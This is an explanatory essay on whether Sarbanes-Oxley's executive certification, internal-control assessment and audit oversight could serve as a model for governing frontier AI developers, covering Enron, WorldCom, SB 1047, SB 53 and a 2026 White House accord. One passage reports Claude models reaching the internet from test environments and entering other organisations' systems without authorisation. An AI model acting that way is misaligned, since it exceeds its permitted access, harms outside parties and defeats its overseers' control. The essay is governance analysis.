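# Sarbanes-Oxley's certification and internal control rules as a model for AI governance

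## What the 2002 law requires, and why it is proposed for AI

The US Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* in July 2002 to protect investors by "improving the accuracy and reliability of corporate disclosures". The law covers how companies with publicly traded shares report their finances. The chief executive and the finance chief must certify those reports. Management must also assess every year whether the company's internal controls work. These are procedures meant to prevent errors or abuse, or to catch them in time, such as a rule that two people must approve any large payment. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls.

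Some writers and policymakers want a similar arrangement for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. These companies largely test their own models for dangers and write up the results themselves. In the White House accord, a voluntary pledge made in September 2026, six AI companies promised parts of the arrangement: internal controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight.

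### Enron, WorldCom and Arthur Andersen

The energy company Enron hid debts and losses in partnerships run by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, and another employee. Accounting rules let a company leave such a partnership's debts off its balance sheet only if an independent owner controlled the partnership and kept money at risk in it equal to at least 3% of its assets. Some of Enron's partnerships did not meet these conditions. Others appeared to insure Enron against losses on its investments, but only Enron had a substantial stake in them. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), written by a committee of Enron's board, estimated that these deals raised reported earnings by almost $1 billion over five quarters. Fastow made at least $30 million from the partnerships. Enron announced in November 2001 that it would correct several years of accounts, and filed for bankruptcy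 within a month.

WorldCom, a telephone company, used a much cruder method. Its largest expense was the cost of carrying calls and data. From early 2001 its finance chief, Scott Sullivan, had staff record $3.5 billion of this expense as assets, the way a company records a new building. Companies deduct an asset's cost from profit gradually, so most of the expense disappeared from current results. For the second quarter of 2001 WorldCom reported a pre-tax profit of $159 million, but without the false entries it would have reported a loss of $401 million. In *Report of Investigation*, written for WorldCom's board after the collapse, Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003) counted more than $9 billion in false or unsupported entries between 1999 and 2002.

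Both companies had the same outside auditor, Arthur Andersen. At Enron, according to Powers and colleagues, Andersen billed $5.7 million for advice on the partnership deals on top of its audit fees, so it was auditing bookkeeping it had helped design. At WorldCom, Andersen relied on the company's controls instead of testing the entries in detail, but it did not test the controls well enough to justify this. Beresford and colleagues found hundreds of huge round-number entries without proper support. One, dated 17 July 2001, was for exactly $560,000,000, the difference between the profit WorldCom reported for the previous quarter and its actual loss. WorldCom's staff repeatedly refused Andersen access to the computerised ledger, and Andersen did not tell the audit committee, the directors responsible for overseeing the accounts. That committee met for as little as three to five hours a year.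 WorldCom's internal auditors found the false assets in the spring of 2002, though their department reported mostly to Sullivan.

Andersen did not survive the Enron scandal. As Enron's troubles became public, the firm told employees to destroy documents under its retention policy (*Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, 2005). Prosecutors charged it with obstruction of justice after plea talks broke down (Brickey, *Andersen's Fall from Grace*, 2003), and a jury convicted it. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the verdict in 2005 because the trial judge had not required the jury to find that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. By then the firm had lost its clients and shrunk from 28,000 US employees to a very small staff (Greenhouse, *Justices Reject Auditor Verdict in Enron Scandal*).

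WorldCom disclosed the false assets on 25 June 2002. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, sued it for fraud the next day, and the Act became law five weeks later. The Act created an independent board, the PCAOB, to oversee auditors. According to *In the Arena*, a speech by a member of that board, a congressional report had recommended an independent overseer in the 1970s, after the Penn Central railroad company went bankrupt. The accountants resisted, the proposal lapsed, and the profession continued to regulate itself until Enron and WorldCom.

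### How the parts fit together

Five provisions carry most of the arrangement.

| Part | Section | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | 302 | Chief executive and finance chief | Sign each quarterly and annual report |
| Management assessment | 404(a) | Management | Judges the controls over financial reporting once a year |
| Attestation | 404(b) | Outside auditor | Gives an opinion on those controls |
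| Audit committee | 301 | Independent directors | Hire, pay and oversee the auditor |
| Public overseer | 101 | PCAOB | Registers, inspects and disciplines auditors |

The table leaves out the duty to keep internal controls because that duty dates from the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. The Open Casebook's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* notes that the 2002 law added disclosure of weaknesses in the controls and the auditor's attestation. Section 302 also makes the signing executives personally responsible for maintaining the controls. Before 2002, a company could neglect its controls without having to publish a conclusion about them.

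Several provisions respond to specific failures at Enron and WorldCom. Section 301 shifts direct responsibility for appointing the auditor and setting its pay from the finance chief to the audit committee. Committee members may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company, and they must set up a way for employees to raise accounting concerns anonymously. Stock exchanges must refuse to list companies that do not comply. Section 201 limits the other services an auditor may sell to a company it audits. Andersen had sold such services to Enron while auditing its books. Section 303 makes it unlawful for executives to mislead or pressure an auditor in order to distort the accounts. WorldCom's managers had altered documents before giving them to Andersen.

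The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks the auditors. Congress created it as a nonprofit corporation under the SEC's supervision and allowed only two of its five members to be current or former accountants.

These requirements concern whether a company's reports are reliable, not whether its business is any good. Had the Act been in force in 2001, WorldCom could have honestly reported its $401 million loss for the second quarter and complied with every section. Its shareholders would have known that they owned part of a failing telephone company.

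### One revenue figure, from the ledger to the inspector

Suppose a company's sales systems record $5 billion of revenue for April to June, but the chief executive has promised investors $5.2 billion. In July, someone at headquarters adds a round $200 million to an account that few employees can see. WorldCom's staff did much the same. They kept a running tally of accounting "opportunities" called "Close the Gap" and booked large revenue items in the weeks after a quarter ended. Beresford and colleagues identified $958 million of improperly recorded revenue.

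The first obstacle should be a control. For example, the accounting system might block an entry of that size until the person posting it attaches a contract or invoice and someone who does not report to them approves it. At WorldCom, a phone call or e-mail from a senior manager was enough to get such an entry posted.

If the entry gets past the control, it reaches the quarterly report, which the chief executive and the finance chief must sign. They certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about serious flaws in the controls and any fraud by people with a significant role in running them. A finance chief who ordered the $200 million entry now has to lie under his own name to the directors and the auditor as well as the public.

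The outside auditor does fairly little at this stage. It reviews the quarterly figures by questioning management and looking for unusual changes, and does a full audit only of the annual accounts. In its June 2002 announcement, WorldCom said that Andersen had audited its 2001 accounts but only reviewed those for the first quarter of 2002.

The annual report requires closer tests. Management checks whether the approval rule worked in practice, for instance by checking a sample of large entries for the second signature and the invoice. If these are missing often enough, management has to report that its controls are not effective. The auditor then tests the controls independently and gives its opinion. It also tests the revenue by tracing entries back to contracts and payments. If the auditor and the finance chief disagree about the $200 million, the audit committee has to resolve the dispute.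 A bookkeeper who saw the entry go in can write to the committee anonymously. Many WorldCom employees who had doubts told the investigators that they had seen no independent way to raise them.

PCAOB inspectors may later choose this audit and read the auditor's working papers to see whether anyone looked at the entry.

Executives sign off on a quarterly figure well before outside auditors test the controls behind it, so a false number for the spring can stand until the following year. A determined finance chief with obedient staff can still get around these checks, though more people now have to lie or ignore the fraud for it to succeed.

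### The argument for copying it

The case for an AI version begins with the fact that customers, investors and governments mostly depend on a developer's own account of its model's safety. The developer chooses the safety tests, runs them, and decides how to describe the results. A favourable description helps sell the model and an unfavourable one may delay its release, so the developer has the same kind of incentive to report good safety results that WorldCom had to report high revenue.

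*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*, a preprint posted in February 2026, lists four conditions that today's AI industry shares with corporate accounting before 2002: insiders know far more than outsiders, their incentives are misaligned, they report on themselves, and no rule requires outsiders to verify their reports. It borrows personal certification, independent audit, an oversight body and internal controls from the Act, and adds two rules with no equivalent in finance. Developers would have to disclose the human-like features they design into their products, which the preprint blames for users' excessive trust and links to deaths by suicide. Companies also could not avoid responsibility for harm by having their AI systems treated as legal persons.

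The idea is older than this one preprint. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, called financial auditing "an obvious referent for AI assurance" in *Financial Assurance* (2024), a chapter of a longer report on AI accountability. Drawing on public comments, it listed several features that AI policy might borrow. One was a requirement that public companies active in AI assess their internal controls over AI risk each year and have an auditor attest to the assessment, which is Section 404 almost word for word. Another was an oversight board for AI auditors, modeled on the PCAOB. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) also argued for a permanent board, but for a different reason. It held that only writing standards for AI audits does harm, because inconsistent standards multiply and are ignored while the technology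 changes, and that a board should keep the audit methods up to date.

Some of the support comes from the accounting profession, which would carry out the audits. NTIA quoted the accounting firm PwC, which recommended the financial reporting system to policymakers as "the gold standard". An opinion piece in Accounting Today argued that accountants had learned through repeated failure what happens when companies certify themselves. The profession's interest in a new market for audits does not make the comparison wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence on what the Act achieved.

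A looser version of the argument treats two different kinds of check as one. A commentary in Fortune (2026) observed that Boeing does not decide alone whether a plane is ready to fly, that drug companies do not have the final say on their own trials, and that public companies do not award themselves clean audits. The aircraft and drug examples concern permission to put a product into use, while the audit concerns whether a statement is true. Sarbanes-Oxley includes only the second kind of check. Under a faithful copy of the Act, a developer could report accurately that its model gives dangerous help to people building weapons, have its chief executive sign the report, pass the audit and release the model anyway, unless another law stopped it. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* seems to go further, since it would extend the scheme to whether a deployment is appropriate, a judgement on the product that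 has no equivalent in the 2002 law.

The history is also more complicated than the preprint's fourth condition implies. Enron and WorldCom had outside auditors, and US public companies had been subject to audit requirements since the reforms that followed the 1929 crash. In 2002 Congress was repairing a verification system about seventy years old, with an established profession and accounting rules that WorldCom's entries plainly broke. AI developers have no comparably settled system. A "Sarbanes-Oxley for AI" would have to create a system of audits, as the 1930s reforms did, and also provide oversight of the auditors, as the 2002 law did. Andersen's record suggests that audits are worth rather little without that oversight.

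The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed private verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme in the spring that lets the state approve up to five such organisations. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers under these schemes, which would give the verifiers a financial reason to go easy on them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. Companies also pay their own financial auditors. Congress kept this arrangement in 2002 but moved the choice of auditor from executives to directors who may accept no fees from the company beyond their pay as directors.

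## Executives who must sign

US public companies already had to file accurate reports before 2002. The Act gave the chief executive and the finance chief a personal duty to involve themselves in how their company gathers the information it reports, as the law firm Carter Ledyard (2020) explains.

### The two certificates

Section 302, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code (2010), lists what both officers must certify:

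1. They have reviewed the report.
2. To their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact (one that would matter to an investor) and omits nothing that would make it misleading.
3. To their knowledge, the financial statements fairly present the company's condition and results.
4. They are responsible for the internal controls, designed them so that important information reaches them, evaluated them within the previous 90 days, and give their conclusions in the report.
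5. They have told the auditor and the audit committee about significant flaws in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or others with a significant role in them.
6. They have indicated whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation.

The officers certify the accounts only as far as they know, so an executive whose staff deceived him can honestly sign a false report. The statements that he reviewed the report and evaluated the controls are about his own actions and have no such qualifier.

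The SEC's rule under Section 302 covers more than bookkeeping. *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*, a summary by GAO, the congressional audit office, notes that companies must also maintain and regularly evaluate "disclosure controls", the procedures for recording and processing everything the reports must contain. That can include lawsuits as well as revenue figures.

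Section 302 carries no prison term of its own, and the SEC enforces it through civil cases. Section 906, which falls under the federal criminal code, requires the same two officers to sign a second, shorter certificate stating that the report "fully complies" with the reporting rules and fairly presents the company's finances "in all material respects". An officer who signs knowing that this is false faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison. If the officer does so "willfully", the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years.

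The words "in all material respects" apply only to the part of the certification about finances. Under a literal reading, an executive could therefore commit a crime by certifying a report with a trivial technical defect. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2002) doubted that courts would accept this reading but could not rule it out.

### What the signature changes

A chief executive accused of fraud will find it harder to say that he leaves the books to others if he has certified that he reviewed the report and evaluated the controls behind it. In 2004 the SEC sued over false certificates at Cedric Kushner Promotions, a boxing promoter. According to *SEC Brings Another Certification Enforcement* (2004), it charged that the chief executive had signed the annual report and the certificate without reading either or doing anything to check them. One lawyer who followed the case thought the SEC would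 probably have sued even without the certificates, because the alleged conduct was so bad.

Executives of large companies cannot check thousands of accounts themselves, so they commonly ask the managers below them to sign similar statements about their own divisions before each filing. A division head who doubts a revenue figure must then raise the doubt or sign for the figure. But these statements can also protect the chief executive, who can produce them as written assurances if the figure turns out to be false. An Insurance Journal (2012) report on the Act's tenth anniversary gave companies' efforts to insulate their top officers as one reason so few people had faced criminal charges over certifications.

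### Investors' reactions in 2002

The best natural experiment on whether sworn certification gives investors new information came just before the Act. On 27 June 2002 the SEC ordered the top executives of 947 large companies to swear to their recent accounts, or to explain under oath why they could not. The deadline for 688 of these companies was 14 August. If the certifications gave investors new information, share prices should have moved when they arrived.

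In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found that neither certifying nor failing to certify moved the share prices of the 688 companies. More than 95% of the companies had certified by the deadline, and the rest were already bankrupt or in well-known accounting trouble, so investors learned little from whether a company certified.

Other studies of the same order found an effect. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, reported that certifying companies' shares rose on average by more than market movements would predict. The gains were larger at companies that were under investigation or had used Arthur Andersen as their auditor. Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, examined 40 banking groups and estimated a gain of 0.85%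 to 1%. The gain on the day of signing was statistically significant only for banks that certified at least five days early. Hirtle suggests that the first few certifications settled most of investors' doubts about the other banks. But all the banks signed within about two weeks, so other banking news from that period might account for part of the rise.

These results are consistent if a signature reassures investors mainly when they have particular reason to doubt a company or find it hard to judge from outside. Frontier developers are hard to judge from outside, so the bank result is more relevant to AI. But a rise in the share price shows only that investors believed the signature. Richard Scrushy, the chief executive of the hospital chain HealthSouth, swore to false accounts on the day of the deadline.

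*Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose executives certified voluntarily were less likely to inflate their earnings. Honest companies may have been readier to volunteer, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when everyone has to sign.

### How often false certificates lead to punishment

In June 2005 a jury acquitted Scrushy on all counts. His trial had looked like the ideal test of the criminal certificate, because two former HealthSouth executives had already pleaded guilty to offences that included breaking the certification rules, and prosecutors had plenty of other evidence.

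The verdict reveals little about Section 906 itself. False certification was one of about three dozen charges, and jurors had to work through a 37-page verdict form, according to The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*. Lawyers told the paper that a jury convinced that Scrushy knew of the fraud would naturally have convicted him of false certification too. This suggests that the criminal certificate adds little to an ordinary fraud charge, because prosecutors have to prove the same guilty knowledge for both.

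The civil rule is easier to use because it covers careless signing as well as lying, but the SEC has hardly used it against careless signing. In *Unflexed Muscle*, Steinberg and Steinberg (2025) found almost no enforcement against the chiefs of S&P 500 companies. Their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog counts fewer than two dozen certification actions from 2020 to 2024, while the SEC brought 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in 2024 alone. In over twenty years, the SEC had apparently brought one case based solely on a knowingly false certificate and none based solely on a negligent one. Insurance Journal counted more than 200 civil cases in the first decade, but the SEC usually adds a certification charge to a fraud claim.

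Steinberg and Steinberg call this a deliberate policy choice. Buell (2024), in *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud*, studied over 100 prosecutions since the 2008 financial crisis and objects to blaming everything on a lack of will. Guilty knowledge is hard to prove, but that does not explain why the SEC has left the negligence rule unused. Enforcement has since weakened further. The SEC began 10 accounting and auditing actions in 2025, 68% fewer than the year before, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity*.

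Few prosecutions could also mean that few executives now dare to lie. Companies' corrections of past accounts fell from 1,790 in 2006 to around 790 a year by 2011, and some lawyers credit the Act. But the Act brought in outside tests of controls and inspections of auditors during those years too, so the totals don't show how much of the fall came from requiring executives to sign.

### Facebook and New York's financial firms

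Regulators have also required executives to certify compliance outside accounting. In 2019 Facebook settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The order the FTC announced requires Mark Zuckerberg to certify every quarter that the company complies with its required privacy programme, and every year that it complies with the whole order. Facebook's compliance officers, whom Zuckerberg cannot remove, must certify separately. Anyone who signs a false certificate can face personal penalties.

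In 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order, and said that an independent assessor had found serious gaps in the privacy programme. It did not accuse Zuckerberg of certifying falsely. His certification evidently did not ensure that the programme was sound.

New York's Department of Financial Services has collected yearly cybersecurity certificates from banks, insurers and other firms since 2018. Under a 2023 amendment, the highest-ranking executive and the head of information security must both sign. A firm that fell short instead files a written acknowledgement listing the requirements it missed and when it will meet them. In 2022 the department fined the cryptocurrency arm of the trading app Robinhood $30 million for failures in its anti-money-laundering and cybersecurity controls, and for certifying compliance despite them. The fine was paid by the company rather than the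 person who signed. Such fines give firms a reason to check before they certify, but they don't show that certified firms suffer fewer breaches.

### The certificate in California's SB 1047

California came close to requiring an AI executive's signature in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered the most expensive AI models, and its early drafts would have required much more than Sarbanes-Oxley does. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes two certificates.

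Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon. A developer that made this "positive safety determination" had to certify it under penalty of perjury. One that could not had to adopt safeguards and certify each year that it was complying, and its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the certification.

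Opponents focused on the first certificate and the threat of prison. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, startup founder Chris Lengerich said developers could not possibly account for a model's hazardous capabilities before training it. In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the industry group Chamber of Progress predicted that perjury threats would drive developers from the state.

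Wiener replied that "good faith mistakes are not perjury", and neither are wrong predictions about a model. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) supports him on the law, noting that a conviction requires proof that the person knew the statement was false and that prosecutors rarely bring the charge. But his reply does not address Lengerich's valid point, because a developer who sincerely believed its forecast would avoid perjury, but the forecast would still be worth little.

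The legislature dropped the determination, and in August Wiener also removed the perjury penalty. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that certificates became "statements of compliance", which developers would send to the state's attorney general. California's ordinary law against filing false documents with a public agency would still have applied.

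The amended clause was in some ways better than the original. The final text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) still required the chief technology officer or a superior to sign a statement each year. The statement had to assess the harms the model might cause and the risk that the company's own safety measures would be insufficient. It also had to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, including which materials he had reviewed. An officer who had signed without reading anything, as the boxing promoter's chief executive did, would have had to lie about what he had reviewed.

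Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were. That objection did not concern the signature requirement.

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law a year later. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It does not require a named officer to certify anything, so only the company is liable for a false statement. The chief executives who joined the White House accord did sign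 it, but they were promising future conduct, whereas a certificate is a recurring statement about what the company has already done.

### What an AI executive could truthfully certify

The dispute over SB 1047 suggests testing any AI certificate by asking whether someone with access to the company's records could show that it was false on the day the executive signed it.

| Statement | Counterpart in finance | What would show it to be false |
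|---|---|---|
| We ran every test our safety framework requires on the version we released | Officers evaluated the controls | Missing test logs, or logs from an earlier version |
| Our report includes the failures we know of | The report omits nothing material | An internal result that the report leaves out |
| We told the board about serious flaws in our safeguards | Officers told the audit committee about flaws in the controls | A warning that reached the executive but not the board |
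| The model is safe | None | Often only the harm itself |

An executive whose company keeps decent records could sign the first three statements today, but nobody can yet know that the last one is true when they sign it. Brookings notes that it is difficult to bring out everything a frontier model can do, so tests that find no problems may simply have missed them.

An executive can certify that "We judge the risk to be low" is his honest judgement and set out the reasons. This certification would be weaker than the financial one under Sarbanes-Oxley, because accountants have detailed rules for what counts as revenue, while AI developers have no agreed rule for how much risk a given test result implies.

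Some critics of personal liability expect it to produce defensive paperwork, and they have some support from finance. Haslem, one of the researchers who found no market reaction in 2002, told Yeager (2007), in *FSU researcher*, that certification "imposes cost, but there's not a lot of benefit". An AI executive could likewise collect signed assurances from every team leader and learn nothing from them. SB 1047's final clause would partly remedy this, because an officer who relied on assurances alone would have to reveal it when listing what he read.

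The danger to candour seems more serious. An executive who may go to prison for leaving out a failure he knew about has a reason to prefer not to know. Staff might then report bad results by phone, or soften them in writing. The usual reply is that the law should punish lies and leave honest mistakes alone, as SB 53's good-faith exception does. New York's acknowledgement form also gives an executive something truthful to sign when the company has fallen short. And if the certificate covers whether the required tests took place, an executive can't avoid the risk by skipping them.

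This reply works less well for tests that nobody required. Suppose that, a week before release, a safety team wants to try a new way of getting past a model's safeguards. If the attempt succeeds, the chief executive will have to sign a disclosure of the result, but if the team never runs the test, he can truthfully sign a clean certificate.

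## Management's assessment of its own controls

An executive can hardly vouch for controls that nobody has tested. Section 404(a) requires management to test the company's controls every year and publish its conclusion. Nearly all US public companies must do this, including small ones that do not need an auditor's opinion on their controls.

### From yardstick to published conclusion

Management starts by choosing a yardstick. The SEC accepts only a recognised framework whose authors consulted the public. Most US companies use the COSO framework, which a committee of accounting and finance associations last revised in 2013. It has five components:

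- Control environment: whether directors and senior managers insist on honest reporting, and who answers to whom.
- Risk assessment: how the company works out what could go wrong.
- Control activities: the approvals, reconciliations and locks themselves.
- Information and communication: whether the people who run the controls get the facts they need and can pass problems upwards.
- Monitoring activities: whether anyone checks that the other four still work.

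The framework divides its components into 17 principles, and management cannot call its controls effective if a component is missing. At WorldCom, staff posted entries whenever a senior manager phoned. The control environment had failed, so another approval form would not have helped.

Management then looks for places where a material error could enter the accounts. Accountants often use about 5% of yearly pre-tax profit as a first guess at what is material, and adjust it for circumstances. If the company whose headquarters added a false $200 million to its revenue earns $1 billion a year before tax, the threshold is about $50 million. One manual revenue entry could reach that sum, but mistakes in the office supplies account could not.

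For each such place, management identifies the control that should stop the error, which here is the approval rule for large entries. Management tests the rule's design by asking whether it would work if everybody obeyed it. The design is bad if the approver reports to the finance chief who wants the higher figure, even when every signature is in place. To test the rule's operation, someone checks a sample of perhaps 25 entries.

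Management has to grade any failures it finds.

| Grade | Meaning | Who must hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The design or operation of a control does not let staff prevent or catch errors in time | The managers responsible |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for the people who oversee the accounts | The auditor and the audit committee |
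| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go unprevented or undetected | Investors as well |

Management grades a control failure by what could have gone wrong. If six entries in the sample lack a signature, the failure is equally serious whether all six are correct or all six are false.

Management must report that its controls are not effective if there is even one material weakness. But this conclusion applies only to the last day of the financial year, so a company that finds a material weakness in March, fixes it and retests the control by autumn can report effective controls at its December year-end.

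### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers they promised:

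1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and they should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
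4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that repairs happen.

The words about hacking followed several incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

The accord has no penalties. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. It also had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

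| What each company has promised to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

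The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors don't have to finish by a set date. The companies agreed on the deadlines with a federal task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

Most parts of the accord have a counterpart in Sarbanes-Oxley.

| Accord | Closest part of the Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Section 302 and the 1977 duty to keep controls | The Act's controls serve accurate accounts, and the accord's serve safe models |
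| Internal team | Management assessment, Section 404(a) | No yearly public conclusion |
| External auditor or evaluator | Attestation, Section 404(b) | No common rules for the work |
| Independent board committee | Audit committee, Section 301 | No stated power to choose the auditor |
| None | Certification, Sections 302 and 906 | The leaders signed once, for future conduct |
| None | PCAOB | Nobody inspects the auditors |

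*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes a similar arrangement called the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies already use, so the resemblance does not mean that anyone copied the Act. The people who run the business manage its risks, specialists support and challenge them, and internal auditors report to the board on both. Outside auditors add another check.

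Section 404(a)'s greatest strength is that it requires management to decide whether its controls are effective, measure them against a standard it did not write, and tell investors the result. The accord is weakest here. Its internal team reports findings to the board committee, and none of its four layers includes a public conclusion about whether the controls are effective. The order of the deadlines is also odd. Each company is to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have minimum standards, so the auditor may arrive before there are settled standards to audit against.

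Wheeler (2026) objects in Brookings' *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Companies under Sarbanes-Oxley also design their own controls, so that freedom alone does not discredit the accord. But those companies cannot make up the standard they assess their controls against, and they break the law if they conceal a material weakness. Neither constraint applies to the accord's signatories. Former FTC chair Lina Khan went further, calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). The auditors' record of regulating themselves before 2002 gives her view some support.

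The signatories present the accord as a first step. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that the companies would do more later and that "this is a start". The text supports him a little, since a sentence quoted in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) leaves room for turning the steps into law over time. The same report notes that the companies already take some of these steps or had promised them before. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) holds that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. By February, outsiders should at least be able to ask each company who its auditor is and whether its board committee has met, but finding out whether any of the controls work will be much harder.

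### Safety frameworks as the yardstick

Two state laws could supply part of what the accord lacks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles the risks of using models internally. New York's RAISE Act will also require published frameworks from 1 January 2027.

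A developer could identify the control meant to ensure that it keeps each promise in its framework, then test that control as a company tests its approval rule for large accounting entries. SB 53 bans materially false statements about compliance with the framework, so a published conclusion from these tests would have some legal weight.

An AI developer writes the framework it is measured against, which would fail the SEC's requirement of an outside author and public consultation, and for good reason. A developer that promises "appropriate" testing before release can hardly break its promise. It could report no failures while a rival with a strict and detailed framework reports three, and a careless reader would trust the wrong company. A developer can also loosen its framework. SB 53 allows this, but the developer must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

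For now, an assessment against the company's own framework could show only that the company follows its policy. Establishing that the policy is good enough would take a common standard from a body outside the companies.

COSO has not written that standard. Its February 2026 guidance on generative AI is for companies that use such systems in their own work, for example to process transactions or reconcile accounts, and it does not list dangers for a frontier developer to test for. Drawing on that guidance, Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* recommends that companies monitor these models continuously instead of checking them at a single point in time, because their outputs vary. This lesson would also apply to developers, which is a reason not to copy Section 404(a)'s year-end date into an AI law.

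### Internal auditors for AI developers

In many companies, internal auditors, who work for the company but report to the board, do much of the testing. Schuett argued in 2023 that frontier developers need them. They could identify risk management practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and take reports from whistleblowers. He concedes that they would slow the company down, that senior managers might capture them, and that their usefulness depends on how well they can recognise a bad practice. WorldCom illustrates both the value and the limits of internal audit. Its internal auditors, who answered mostly to the finance chief, found the fraud, but only after more than a year.

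Schuett also cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention in other industries. These are associations, and a well-run company may be more likely to have both internal audit and these outcomes.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) breaks the idea down into a set of choices. They start by noting that developers obtain security certificates and pay outside groups to test particular capabilities of their models, but there is little evidence that anyone checks whether developers comply with their own safety frameworks.

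Auditors could work at three levels. They could examine the model itself, including whether the tests of its dangers are valid and whether its safeguards block harmful requests. This gives the most direct evidence, but it is expensive and goes out of date quickly because people keep finding new ways past the safeguards. They could examine the systems around the model, such as access controls, activity logs and protection against theft. Or they could examine how the company makes decisions, including who may approve a release and who may override a refusal. These audits cost least and stay valid longest, but a company with good decision procedures can still have a dangerous model.

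Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists, because the company can then limit who sees its most sensitive material. They would audit some subjects more often than others. Major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three of them, some perhaps already withdrawn.

Their paper also points to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how they identify and reduce the gravest risks, and to report the results to the board. This assessment can address whether a company's policy is adequate as well as whether the company followed it, but it stays inside the company.

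### Two early releases out of twenty

A hypothetical example shows how the method of Section 404(a) could help an AI developer and where it would fall short. Suppose a company's framework forbids staff to use a new model until its danger tests are complete. Over the year, the company releases 20 models to its staff. Its internal auditors compare the date each model was first used with the date its last test finished, and find that staff used two of the models before testing was complete.

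The control is poorly designed, because the rule relies on research managers remembering to wait, and nothing in the computer system withholds access. It also operates poorly, with a failure rate of 10%. So the company has at least a deficiency.

In finance, the next step would be mostly arithmetic. Suppose an approval rule for payments failed at the same rate at the company with the $50 million threshold. If the rule covers $20 million of payments a year, its failure cannot cause a material misstatement. If it covers $2 billion, about $200 million may have been paid without the required approval, and management probably has a material weakness unless another control would have caught the errors.

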